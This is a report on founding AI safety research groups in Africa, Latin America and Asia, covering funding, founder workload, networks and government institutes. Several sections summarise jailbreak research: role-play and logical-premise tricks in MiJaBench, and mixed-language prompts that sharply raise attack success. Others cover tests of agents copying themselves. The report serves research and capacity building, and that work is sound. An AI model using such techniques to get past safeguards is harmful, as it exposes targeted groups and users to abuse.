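Few founders will get all of this. Employment should usually come first, because people on local contracts gain experience the group can use again. For a junior researcher, first authorship may matter more than anything else in the table, so a founder shouldn't give it up on the researcher's behalf. Asking fellows to list a local institution on their papers has no downside for the partner, and would have made the South African contribution to Kundu's paper visible.

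Partners in AI safety research need to agree on more than who owns the data. Criminals could also use a collection of isiZulu prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, so the partners should agree on who will warn the developer and how long to wait before publishing. Habermolt's agents store notes on their users' opinions, and someone has to look after these notes, and delete them on request, long after a three-month fellowship ends.

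The founder also needs an alternative to relying on one partner. AI Safety South Africa raised money from several funders, which makes it easier to refuse a bad condition from one of them. A group with a single partner can still ask to spend the same money differently. For example, taking nine fellows instead of ten would have saved about $13,300 in stipend, housing, travel and meals. That would pay for more than four months of a local post after the visiting fellows left, at the rate BAISH proposed for its staff.

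## Doing frontier research while building the organisation

Agreeing terms with a partner is one more job for a founder who may already be teaching a course, writing the next grant application and trying to finish a paper. The paper usually suffers most. A researcher tracing a fault in an experiment has to keep many details in mind, and a half-hour call about payroll can disrupt a whole morning's work. Results also become outdated quickly. Work that takes a full-time team three months may take a part-time founder a year, and by then developers will have replaced the models it tested. But the founder can't put off running the organisation until the paper is finished. Staff need their pay on a fixed day, fellows need help when they get stuck, and a missed grant deadline can close the group.

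Many founders keep doing research while running the organisation, for good reasons. A published result shows funders and mentors abroad that an unknown group can do the work, and an established researcher is more likely to reply to someone who has already extended one of their papers. By doing research, founders also learn what to train people for. Someone who has never built an evaluation can follow another organisation's syllabus but may not notice which skills it leaves out.

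### A founder's week

Suppose, for illustration, that a founder works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them on operations and three on each junior researcher. With *n* junior researchers, the founder has 50 − 20 − 3*n* hours left for their own research. In the last column, an operations hire takes over 12 of the 20 operations hours.

| Junior researchers | Research hours without the hire | Research hours with the hire |
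|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 42 |
| 5 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 |

With five juniors, the operations hire raises the founder's research time from 15 hours to 27. Taking on four more juniors would use up all 12 hours gained. A supervisor for the original five would free 15 hours, slightly more than the operations hire does, but such people cost more and are much harder to find.

In practice, the founder also has to manage the new hire, and 15 hours scattered over five afternoons produce less research than two clear days. Moving all the meetings into the other three days takes no extra time or money and may help as much as a few more hours of research.

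Outside help can reduce the time a founder spends on legal work and grant administration. In *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*, the founder of Formation Research in London estimates that these tasks took about 5% of a 50-hour week. BlueDot Impact and Impact Ops, a support organisation, did much of the remaining legal and administrative work. Even so, the founder needed about nine months of full-time work to make solid progress, and was still recruiting a team after roughly 18 months.

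The same founder got much less done working remotely than at the London Initiative for Safe AI, where daily conversations meant constantly explaining and rethinking the plan. A founder in Lusaka has no such office nearby, but could more easily copy the first founder's unofficial board of trustees, whose members gave an hour every three months and occasionally read a document.

### Bounties, a paper and a grant in Cape Town

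AI Safety South Africa did evaluation research while running introductory courses and preparing its 2026 fellowship. Its founder, Leo Hyams, led a team of four that completed four evaluation bounties for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*.

Through its *Evals bounty*, AISI sought tests of what AI agents can do without supervision, such as whether one could copy itself across the internet. Applicants had to submit a design by December 2024. Those selected received £2,000 for computing and had until mid-March 2025 at the latest to build the test. AISI expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or about £3,000–15,000 for a successful task. At those rates, four bounties would bring in £12,000–60,000, though actual payments may have differed.

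A bounty suits a new group well. AISI's technical staff reviewed each design and gave feedback while teams built their tests, which partly made up for the lack of a senior researcher. The main drawback is that a team whose test fails the criteria is paid little more than its computing costs.

Jaco du Toit, who presented the bounty work at AI Safety Cape Town's *Community Update*, then worked with Hyams on a cheaper way to test agents. Long, realistic tasks may be the best guide to how an agent performs on its own, but they are expensive to build and run. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, 2025) describes short artificial tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, three abilities the researchers thought an agent needs before it can manage long tasks. They compared the scores with results on SWE-bench, where agents have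 to fix real software faults.

One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Results on one test that took an agent only about ten steps correlated closely with results on many tests that took hundreds. If these results hold up, a lab with little money could estimate an agent's abilities at a small fraction of the usual cost.

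Brown and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores had large error bars. Newer models tend to beat older ones on almost any test, so high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The results would be more convincing if the short tests could predict which of two equally recent models does better.

The fundraising page lists Hyams as the paper's lead author, but the conference lists Samuel Brown first and Hyams third of four authors. Hyams may have led the project without writing most of the paper. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, where review is usually lighter than for the main conference.

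By about October 2025, before the conference took place, the group had won its grant from AISI's Challenge Fund for research on the same subject. The work behind the paper may have helped, though its publication came too late to do so, and AISI already knew the team from the bounties. For a group that wants a large grant, a small paid task for the same funder may be a good first step.

Hyams had help with the organisation, including from an operations generalist, an event organiser and a strategic director. The research continued after the paper. At the end of 2025, Du Toit was due to speak about short tests for agents that might copy themselves, according to AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks*.

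### The dispute over founders

People in the field disagree about whether funders should encourage more founders to learn research and management at the same time. Marius Hobbhahn argued for new organisations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), shortly after founding Apollo Research. He guessed that there were two to twenty times as many capable people as available places, depending on how much training they would need first. He argued that little would be lost if an organisation failed, because most of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and they would leave with new skills.

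Hobbhahn also thought that people could learn research leadership. A junior team could spend its first year repeating and extending other people's work and develop its own agenda later. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000–300,000 per person for a year. $100,000 would pay nearly three people at the rate BAISH proposed for its staff in Buenos Aires.

Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on grants for technical safety research. She replied under Hobbhahn's post that grants to new organisations, particularly those with young and inexperienced founders, often led to complications that other grants did not. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to retrain or do a doctorate.

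In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025), who helps run MATS, attributed the problem to status. He argued that researchers get more prestige, better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers than people who build organisations, so potential founders go elsewhere. He said the number of working researchers was growing by only 25% a year. At that rate the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, well short of the tenfold to hundredfold growth he had in mind. Kidd acknowledged a conflict of interest and said he had less evidence than he would like.

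More status wouldn't fix the problem Kidd's critics raised. A safety group working on the wrong problem can keep winning grants, whereas a software company that builds the wrong product runs out of customers. One commenter on his post concluded that safety founders need their own understanding of AI risk far more than ordinary founders need a theory of their market. An interpretability researcher who mentors for MATS added that founders constantly have to make hard judgements with little clear feedback and nobody to defer to. The researcher generally recommended getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation, and struggled to think of one that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

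Kidd accepted that strong researchers should found research organisations, but thought people starting a training programme, an advocacy group or a product company could learn on the job. Others doubted even that, since someone who doesn't understand a field will find it hard to build it.

This argument was mostly about people who might get a job or a mentor in London or Berkeley instead. A graduate in Dodoma usually can't, so Hobbhahn's claim that failure wastes little is stronger there. The warning about feedback is stronger too, because a founder with no experienced colleagues nearby can go wrong for longer before anybody notices. A funder can reduce that risk by backing inexperienced founders who have an experienced partner, even one abroad, and who have outsiders judge their early projects. The Cape Town bounties are a good example of such a project.

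### A new team inside an older organisation

One commenter on Hobbhahn's post wanted new groups to start inside existing organisations and under their leadership. Arcadia Impact, which already ran research programmes in London, did roughly this in 2026. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes its new alignment team after four months, when the team had eight people and worked closely with AISI's alignment team. Its three projects were on understanding what motivates a model, supervising AI work that people can't easily check, and automating alignment research.

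Arcadia won funding from AISI's Alignment Project on a promise to build a team, then hired seven researchers at once. To choose them, it paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, and graded the proposals anonymously. Those tests alone cost about $10,000, twice the total AI Safety East Africa asked for to keep going.

Andrew Draganov, the research lead, also became the programme manager as other work piled up. The team soon advertised for a new programme manager and for someone to handle communications and operations. This well-funded London team had the same conflict between doing research and running the organisation as a volunteer group, but within months it could try to resolve it by hiring.

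A small group could copy the hiring method on a smaller budget. Draganov thought the proposals and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the whole process, and that the interviews mainly helped judge fit. Paying ten finalists $50 each for a shorter test would cost $500.

### What a small lab can afford to study

Researchers can do many evaluations without training new models, as long as they have well-designed tests and enough money to run a model on them. Interpretability also requires access to a model's weights and activations, which open-weight models provide.

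The memory needed to load a model, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, which requires a good graphics card. Compressed to four bits, it takes about 4 gigabytes and fits on many laptops. Compression can change a model's answers, so researchers should repeat important results on the uncompressed version.

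*The African Trust Safety LLM Challenge* describes a contest on African languages in which compressed models let people take part without renting computing power. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks designed to make language models misbehave. After checking them, the organisers had 4,216 reproducible tests, about a tenth of the number submitted, according to the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from the mobile industry association GSMA. Writing attacks takes fewer resources than checking them, so a group planning such a contest should budget mainly for checking.

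Free software helps too. In June 2026 AISI began publishing parts of the software behind its evaluations. Another Arcadia team maintains Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests whose users include AISI and the American research organisations METR and RAND. But free tools still need maintainers, and Manifund's *Inspect Evals* is an appeal for $50,000 to keep the project running while it looks for other funders.

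Research on safety in neglected languages costs little and addresses a large unsolved problem. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise their own studies of it in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*. In one study, attacks in plain English succeeded about 9% of the time. When rephrased in a mixture of languages, such as Hindi and English in one sentence, they succeeded about 69% of the time, and more than 90% in some Hindi and Arabic cases. Millions of people write this way every day, so exploiting the weakness doesn't require a clever attacker.

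Banerjee and colleagues also studied why this happens. In mixed-language text, the model pays less attention to the words that signal danger and more to harmless ones nearby. A correction that restored attention to those words recovered about 80% of the lost safety without retraining the whole model. In another study, adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters made it safer in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while preserving its general abilities. A university group could afford this kind of work, though only on models whose weights are open.

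### How MiJaBench works

MiJaBench, the Brazilian test of whether models protect some minority groups better than others, is the most developed example from Latin America. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, built each of its prompts from three ingredients:

1. A hateful statement about one group. They drew 2,000 per group from existing collections, covering 13 groups in English and 9 in Portuguese, or 16 different groups altogether.
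2. A fictional setting, from a stock of 8,400 that ranged from history to science fiction.
3. One of four tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, such as giving the model a character to play or presenting the hateful claim as a logical premise.

An open Chinese model, Qwen-3-235B, combined the ingredients into 44,000 prompts, of which 39 were faulty. The remaining 43,961 went to 14 models, which gave 615,454 responses. Three large language models voted on whether each response was safe. On a sample of 2,112 responses labelled by human experts, the result of the vote matched the experts' label 90.5% of the time.

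The main measure is the defence rate, the share of attacks a model resists. Within a single model, the rate varied by up to 42 percentage points depending on the group under attack. For the groups that appear in both languages, the table gives the difference from the average defence rate in percentage points.

| Group under attack | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
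| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Indigenous peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Defence rates often varied more between groups in larger models. The smallest Qwen model resisted 2% of English attacks and the largest resisted 16%. But the largest resisted 31% of attacks on Black people and only 7–8% of those on people with mental or physical disabilities. This is partly because a model that resists almost no attacks can't differ much between groups. However, a Llama model with only one billion parameters resisted 36% overall, with about the same spread as the largest Qwen model, so a high defence rate doesn't require a large model.

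To try to fix the problem, Brito and colleagues then trained the small Llama model on pairs of answers, one harmful and one a refusal, so that it learned to prefer the refusal. When they left out every example about Native Americans, the defence rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%. When they left out the logical-premise trick instead, resistance to it rose from 6% to 39%.

The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned a general idea of harm, but it could instead have learned to refuse more requests of every kind. The benchmark contains no harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Adding a few thousand ordinary questions about the same groups would be an easy way to tell which it learned. The two commercial models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, are now old, so the exact rates probably don't describe current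 products.

Running all 14 models and three judges takes more computing power than most volunteer groups have, but a smaller study could find the main effect. With *n* prompts per group, the 95% margin of error on a defence rate is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 2 percentage points for 2,000 prompts and 7 for 200. With 200 prompts per group, the margin on the difference between two groups is about 10 points. That is enough to detect the 20-point gap in defence rates between Black and disabled people in English with a tenth of the prompts, but too imprecise to rank groups that are only a few points apart.

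MiJaBench came from a centre for immersive technologies at the Federal University of Goiás, and a Brazilian government project on building "digital humans" paid for at least part of it. The university also had an ethics committee to approve the work with human annotators. Neither the centre nor the grant was set up for AI safety, which supports placing safety researchers inside general institutes.

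### Are local topics an advantage?

Local knowledge improved MiJaBench. The team used hateful statements originally written in Portuguese because translation can destroy their meaning. An American slur involving watermelons, for example, isn't offensive in Portuguese. The Portuguese part also covers immigrants and elderly people, whom the English part leaves out.

Yet the largest gaps are in English, and a team in California could have found them without knowing Portuguese. The main result depended less on the language than on the Brazilians' question of whom a "safe" model protects. Comparisons between the two languages are also uncertain, because the hateful statements came from different collections.

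AI tools are making it easier for outsiders to cover many languages, and one team can now produce a large benchmark without an office in any of the countries concerned. *Minionese* (2026) starts with 385 harmful English prompts, pairs each with a harmless version written mostly by GPT-5.4, and applies four kinds of linguistic manipulation in 18 languages, for a total of 55,440 prompts. Human reviewers checked that the harmless versions matched the originals in structure and length.

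Translated prompts still carry their original assumptions. An English list of harmful requests won't include a scam that exists only on Zambian mobile-money networks. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of culturally specific attacks in African languages, points out that researchers have developed and tested attack methods almost exclusively in English. Local researchers still have an advantage in knowing which harms to look for and whether a strange answer is dangerous or merely clumsy, though less of one in producing sentences.

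A focus on local topics can also limit researchers. If funders expect African researchers to test African languages, someone in Nairobi who wants to study whether models deceive their developers may find it harder to get a grant. The Cape Town group's work on short agent tests was not specific to South Africa, and the group still won British funding for research on evaluations. WhiteBox's fellows in Manila also worked on general problems.

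The best projects use local material to answer a general question. One such question, which matters to everyone worried about more capable systems, is whether safety training teaches a model what harm is or only a list of things to refuse. A good test is to make the same request in a different language or about a different target, and people who speak several languages are well placed to run it.

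### What AI agents change

By 2026 AI agents could do some of this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

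In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two human researchers reached a score of 0.23 in seven days. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 after another five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The experiments used two models of about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, small enough for a modest lab to run, and the code is public.

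This is both an opportunity and a threat for a lab in a poorer country. At the BAISH rate, an organiser in Buenos Aires working 160 hours a month costs about $19 an hour, slightly less than an agent. Agents cost about the same everywhere, so low salaries in cities such as Manila and Cape Town will be less of an advantage as agents take over more of the work.

Agents work best on problems that come with a score, but a high score can mislead. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, an online summary of the experiment, reports that the winning method improved a commercial Claude model by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, goes further by having Claude train models to do better on public tests of problems such as deception and flattery. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the success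 of alignment research is extremely hard to measure.

This gives small labs a useful job, because agents need good tests to work against. A careful isiZulu benchmark could help agents at any company make models safer in isiZulu. The lab should keep part of the benchmark private, so it can check whether a model has become safer or has only learned the published questions.

Agents can also save time on operations, as they did for the organiser in Bogotá. If they took over six of the 20 operations hours in the illustration, a founder with five juniors would have 21 hours for research instead of 15, without hiring anyone else. The founder would spend some of the saved time checking the agents' work, since a tax office or funder will hold a person responsible for mistakes. And once agents let every applicant produce a polished proposal, funders may rely even more on references, which would hurt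 founders whom nobody in London or San Francisco knows.

Cheap labour from agents doesn't give a lab access to unreleased models or to the internal workings of closed ones. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* warns that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access, and that tighter security will make it harder to get. Money can solve part of the problem. Besides grants, AISI can offer Alignment Project teams cloud computing, credits for using commercial models and an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with.

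The researcher may be the most valuable of these for an isolated group. Wen and colleagues say their field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. When agents run the experiments, someone still has to choose among those directions and notice when a result is wrong. Training programmes should probably spend less time on routine coding and more on these skills. For example, a teacher could give trainees an agent's finished study with a serious mistake hidden in it and ask whether they would publish it.

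## Regional networks and government institutes

A small lab in Lusaka can rent the same AI agents as one in London, but it may have nobody nearby who can tell whether the results are right. It can get some help checking them by joining a network of other small groups.

A regional network lets small groups share resources and act together. A mentor with time for three projects can take one each from Kampala, Accra and Lusaka, even if no single group has three worth supervising. If ten groups write safety tests in the same format, each covering one language, every group can test a new model in ten languages. A directory of researchers helps funders such as Coefficient Giving find people they would otherwise miss. Ten groups that each spend $10,000 a year could together meet the $100,000 minimum that one fiscal sponsor requires. A ministry drafting an AI law is more likely to answer a letter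 from thirty groups than one from a single reading group.

Central coordination also saves work. Ten groups would need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2) if each made one with every other group, but only ten if each made one with a central network.

A regional network doesn't normally employ researchers long-term. Its members keep their own jobs and grants, and volunteers do most of the coordinating. If it raises enough money to hire permanent staff, it becomes an institution, with the same payroll and fundraising problems as any other.

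### The Deep Learning Indaba and Masakhane

Africa's two best-known machine-learning networks are older than its AI safety groups. The Deep Learning Indaba is a yearly gathering of students and researchers, named after the isiZulu word for a meeting on important matters. Its founders, from South African universities and companies such as DeepMind, held the first one in Johannesburg in 2017 for about 300 people. Later gatherings were in Stellenbosch, Nairobi, Tunis, Accra, Dakar and Kigali.

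The Indaba grew mainly through smaller events called IndabaX, which local teams ran in their own countries from 2018 with some money and guidance from the main organisers. In 2019, more than 20 countries held one. The central team didn't have to find venues or identify good students in each country.

Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus started Masakhane in 2019 to build translation and other language tools for African languages. The name means "we build together" in isiZulu. Anyone could join the online meetings, and the organisers shared a ready-made program that newcomers could use to train a translation model for their own language. By 2020 the members had published a paper with translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages. Wilhelmina Nekoto was the first author, and some of the dozens of contributors had no formal training in research.

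Masakhane now also has a more permanent body, the Masakhane African Language Hub, which Chenai Chair directs. Chair said in February 2026 that Masakhane was working on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

Lelapa AI is the clearest example of an organisation with roots in both networks, since Abbott's co-founder Benjamin Rosman had helped start the Indaba. Researchers have also formed more specialised communities, such as Sisonke Biotik, which applies machine learning to biology and health. A yearly event and a shared project made these people much more likely to meet, though they might have met anyway.

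AI safety groups can copy part of this approach. Masakhane's work divided by language, so each newcomer brought something the network needed. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests divide the same way, but research on whether a model deceives its developers doesn't. The Indaba also had an easier task because its students could take their skills to banks, phone companies and start-ups, while few local jobs in AI safety exist yet.

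### LANAIS and the Global South Network

The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) held its launch event online on 28 June 2025. Its founders had noticed that people in the region worked in isolation and with little money. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI followed on 20 February 2026, at a large government summit in New Delhi.

| | LANAIS | Global South Network |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Latin Americans interested in AI safety | Five research and policy organisations |
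| Members | Individuals who sign up; no total given at launch | Organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America; no total given at launch |
| Money | None announced at launch | No budget announced at launch |
| Plans | Directory and map, career guides, events, help for new local groups | Five research and policy projects |

The directory could be LANAIS's most useful product. McAleese's list of safety organisations left out the region's groups, and a public directory would make them harder for outsiders to overlook. It is easy to create, but somebody has to keep updating it as people move and groups close.

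The Global South Network started with more capacity because its founders already had staff. They are Digital Futures Lab in India, the responsible AI centre at the technology institute IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps. At the launch, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab announced five projects for the coming year:

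- tests of how well models work in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve the reporting of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- an evaluation of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests might catch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. A developer could learn this from one midwife, but only if it knew to ask about it.

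Aneja's five projects were plans, and the launch alone doesn't show that the network can deliver them. The network's independence will also need monitoring because Microsoft, whose models such tests would cover, promised infrastructure investment and data, according to Digital Watch.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, warned at the same event that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China and through the United Nations, and he wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. The same few experts tend to serve on all of them. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, for example, spoke at the launch and then at a round table on African AI safety immediately afterwards. Each new network takes more of these experts' time, so merging networks or sharing a calendar may help more than starting another one.

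### Institutes on paper and institutes with staff

A government can offer permanent salaries, which a network can't. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI systems and advises the state on their risks. Britain announced the first in November 2023, and several countries with institutes later formed an international network. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen. It lists Kenya and Singapore as the network's only members from the Global South. Thigo counts only Kenya, presumably because Singapore is a high-income country.

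In Africa, Latin America and India, most of what governments and researchers call institutes had not become working organisations by autumn 2026.

| Place | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | A seat in the international network and a scheme for supervising new AI applications | A dedicated institute |
| India | Thirteen funded or planned safety projects and an advertised director's post | Formal creation of the institute, as of early October |
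| Brazil | A proposal for a Safety and Opportunities Institute | A mandate and a budget, as of mid-2026 |
| African Union | Several researchers' proposals | A decision, a host and a budget |

**Kenya.** Thigo has represented Kenya in the international network, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa in August 2025. Almost a year later, Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, described Kenya's membership and its regulatory sandbox, in which the Communications Authority supervises new AI applications, as first steps. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, wrote that these efforts still needed the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems. The policy was still a draft awaiting validation, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*.

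Kenya has been quicker to sign and plan declarations. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reports that in September 2026 it was working with countries including Australia and Britain on an AI safety declaration with a particular focus on children. Later that month it signed a separate declaration with Anthropic, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a framework for cooperation that includes safety evaluation, but the declaration came without funding, computing power or a timetable.

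**India.** Sources disagree about whether India's institute exists. The government announced it in January 2025 as a hub whose partner universities and companies would carry out safety projects (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). By March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that the institute was already working. Yet the ministry didn't advertise for a director until May, and on 29 July the government still described the institute as "being established", according to a lawyer quoted in Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*. In September, Shinde (2026) called it established in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*.

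*India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that on 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the national IndiaAI Mission, said that 13 projects were in place and more would follow once the institute was formally constituted. His statement is the best evidence that India had a safety research programme but not yet the organisation meant to run it.

The hub design partly explains the confusion. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) reported that Indian companies feared another bureaucracy. It suggested a physical centre at a leading technical university with links to existing groups. Under this design, partners can start work before the centre has any staff, so a government can call the institute active before it has a director. By autumn 2026, Chaudhuri was complaining in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety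 Institute* that no Indian body was dedicated to independently testing the models released to Indian users. The article compares the institute's importance to that of the country's atomic energy commission and space agency.

Slow spending is a problem for the whole IndiaAI Mission. *India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) reports that the government approved over 103 billion rupees for five years but released only about 4 billion in the first two. That is less than 4% of the total, compared with 40% at an even pace. Most of the approved money is for computing power, start-ups and other things besides safety, so the figure doesn't show what the institute will receive. But it suggests that the institute's money, like INSAIT's, may arrive much more slowly than promised. India created two bodies in April 2026 to coordinate ministries and give expert advice, according to Mint's *AI governance*,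 but neither offers researchers a career.

**Brazil.** Money for a Brazilian institute would probably have to come from a small part of the national AI plan. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 and gives less than 0.5% of it, or at most $21 million, to oversight and governance. Even if all of that went to the proposed Safety and Opportunities Institute, it would fund an average-sized institute for about two years.

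Researchers have proposed two ways to pool Africa's scarce experts. Wiaterek and colleagues would start with a temporary working group under the Africa AI Council, a body started by an alliance of 40 African countries. The group would draw on experts already working in the region and lead to a permanent task force. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an institute that would test African-made models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier systems. The paper also proposes that the African Union hold a yearly safety forum with a mandate of at least ten years.

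The working group is the more realistic place to start, because it needs only a host and some of its members' time. Orembo favours a regional institute under the African Union, arguing that 54 countries can't each build their own. That is surely true of most of them, but their governments would still have to agree on where to put the institute and who pays for it. Some may not wait for such an agreement. Eswatini has launched an AI standards centre intended to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

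### Do these institutes test the right systems?

In July 2026 Galdon Clavell and Magaard, of the auditing organisation Eticas, argued that AI safety institutes overlook the systems already making decisions about people. They say that the institutes test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons, but that none has a mandate to monitor AI after a hospital or ministry starts using it. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin American public services alone, but Eticas found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments across the Global South in ten years.

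One of Eticas's own audits shows what a frontier test would miss. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for risk each month, and suggested an alert for the top 5%. The model predicted whether the authorities would place a child in a protection programme away from the family, which happened to about 3 in every 1,000. Its advertised score was 0.94, the probability that it would rank a child who was later separated above one who wasn't, with both chosen at random.

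At the alert threshold, however, the system caught only 73% of the children who were later separated. Out of 1,000 children, it would flag 50, including about two of the three who would later be separated. The other 48 would not be separated, though some may have needed help for other reasons. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, whom its developers had left out of the training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

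Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of auditors, so both have an interest in more auditing, but the gap they describe is real. Orembo makes a similar distinction between what a model can do and what happens when a particular institution uses it, while accepting that frontier risks deserve serious attention.

Defenders of the institutes can reply that few other bodies have access to models before release, and that a staff of a few dozen can't also inspect every welfare system in the country. Data protection authorities, health regulators and public auditors could inspect those systems instead. Critics answer that rich countries have such bodies, but many poorer ones don't, or have them only in law. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that 36 of Africa's 54 countries have passed data protection laws, but a law doesn't give a regulator staff who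 can examine a model.

The plans for new institutes already partly answer the criticism. The proposed African institute would test locally developed models, and Chaudhuri wants India's to check whether systems work in Indian languages and settings. The opposite danger is that a small institute spends all its time on chatbots and benefit systems and leaves research on loss of control to Britain and the United States. Thigo took a middle position at the February round table. He said that some scientists should study rogue AI but that the existential threats to Africa were to democracy, social harmony and human agency, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). A new institute could sensibly begin by testing how imported frontier models behave in local languages and public services, which would teach its staff skills they need to study both everyday applications and loss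 of control.

Institutes don't have to pay for all the audits either. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to require an independent evaluation of the AI systems they fund. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned such an evaluation of a Brazilian hospital system and published it in full. If more funders did this, founder-built safety groups could earn money from work that benefits people nearby. Eticas and Germany's development agency have also published the method behind 13 lighter assessments in Africa and Asia, so a new group could start with their templates.

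### Why founders and governments need each other

Thigo said at the round table that most African governments lack a comprehensive AI policy and the technical talent to carry one out. Small groups have some of that talent, and Wiaterek and colleagues suggest building the African task force on existing centres such as Abungu's own ILINA Program. Governments can also buy work from a group without hiring its staff, as Britain's institute did when it paid the Cape Town team for evaluations.

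Founders need things that only a government can provide. Amnesty International tried to audit an algorithm that the Indian state of Telangana uses in its welfare system, but couldn't get access to it. A public institute with legal powers could demand access, or authorise a university or non-profit to do the work. Public money would also make local groups less dependent on foreign donors, and groups that train students would have the institute as a domestic employer to send them to.

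That employer could also take the group's best people. A researcher on a six-month grant will find a permanent government job hard to refuse. Suppose a country has six people who can supervise safety research across three groups, each supervising four juniors. If a new institute hired four of them, 16 juniors would lose their supervisor and two of the groups might close.

An institute can avoid most of this damage without much time or money. WhiteBox asked its mentors for 45 minutes a week per fellow. At that rate, a supervisor with four juniors needs three hours a week for meetings, so the institute could write into each contract half a day a week with the employee's old group. It could also share appointments with a university, or pay groups to run tests and include their overhead in the price. India's hub model leaves researchers with their existing employers, which protects small groups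 from losing staff, but project money alone won't pay the groups' rent.

Losing an expert to a government institute at home is much better than losing one to San Francisco, because the researcher stays in the country and may later hire the group's trainees. The greater risk is that someone leaves a working group for an institute that has been announced but has no money yet. Founders should try to keep such people part-time until the government has funded the post.

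Independent groups also remain useful after an institute opens, because officials may not want to publish test results that embarrass their own ministry. The unpublished audit of the child-risk model is an example. An independently funded group outside the government can publish its findings, provided it hasn't given up that right in exchange for access.

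## What the programmes have achieved and how long they last

A donor or ministry deciding whether to fund an independent group or a new institute will want to know what earlier programmes achieved. Most of the published evidence comes from the programmes' organisers, and each measure of success leaves something out.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Course completions | Whether people kept attending | Whether they learned anything or ever used it |
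| Papers | Whether a team can finish a piece of research | Who did the work, and whether it changed anything |
| Placements | Whether employers and fellowships want the graduates | Whether they would have got in anyway, and how long they stay |
| People in the field years later | Whether their interest lasted | Those who ignore the survey, and the quality of everyone's work |
| Organisations that outlive their first grant | Whether anyone would pay again | Whether they still do safety research |

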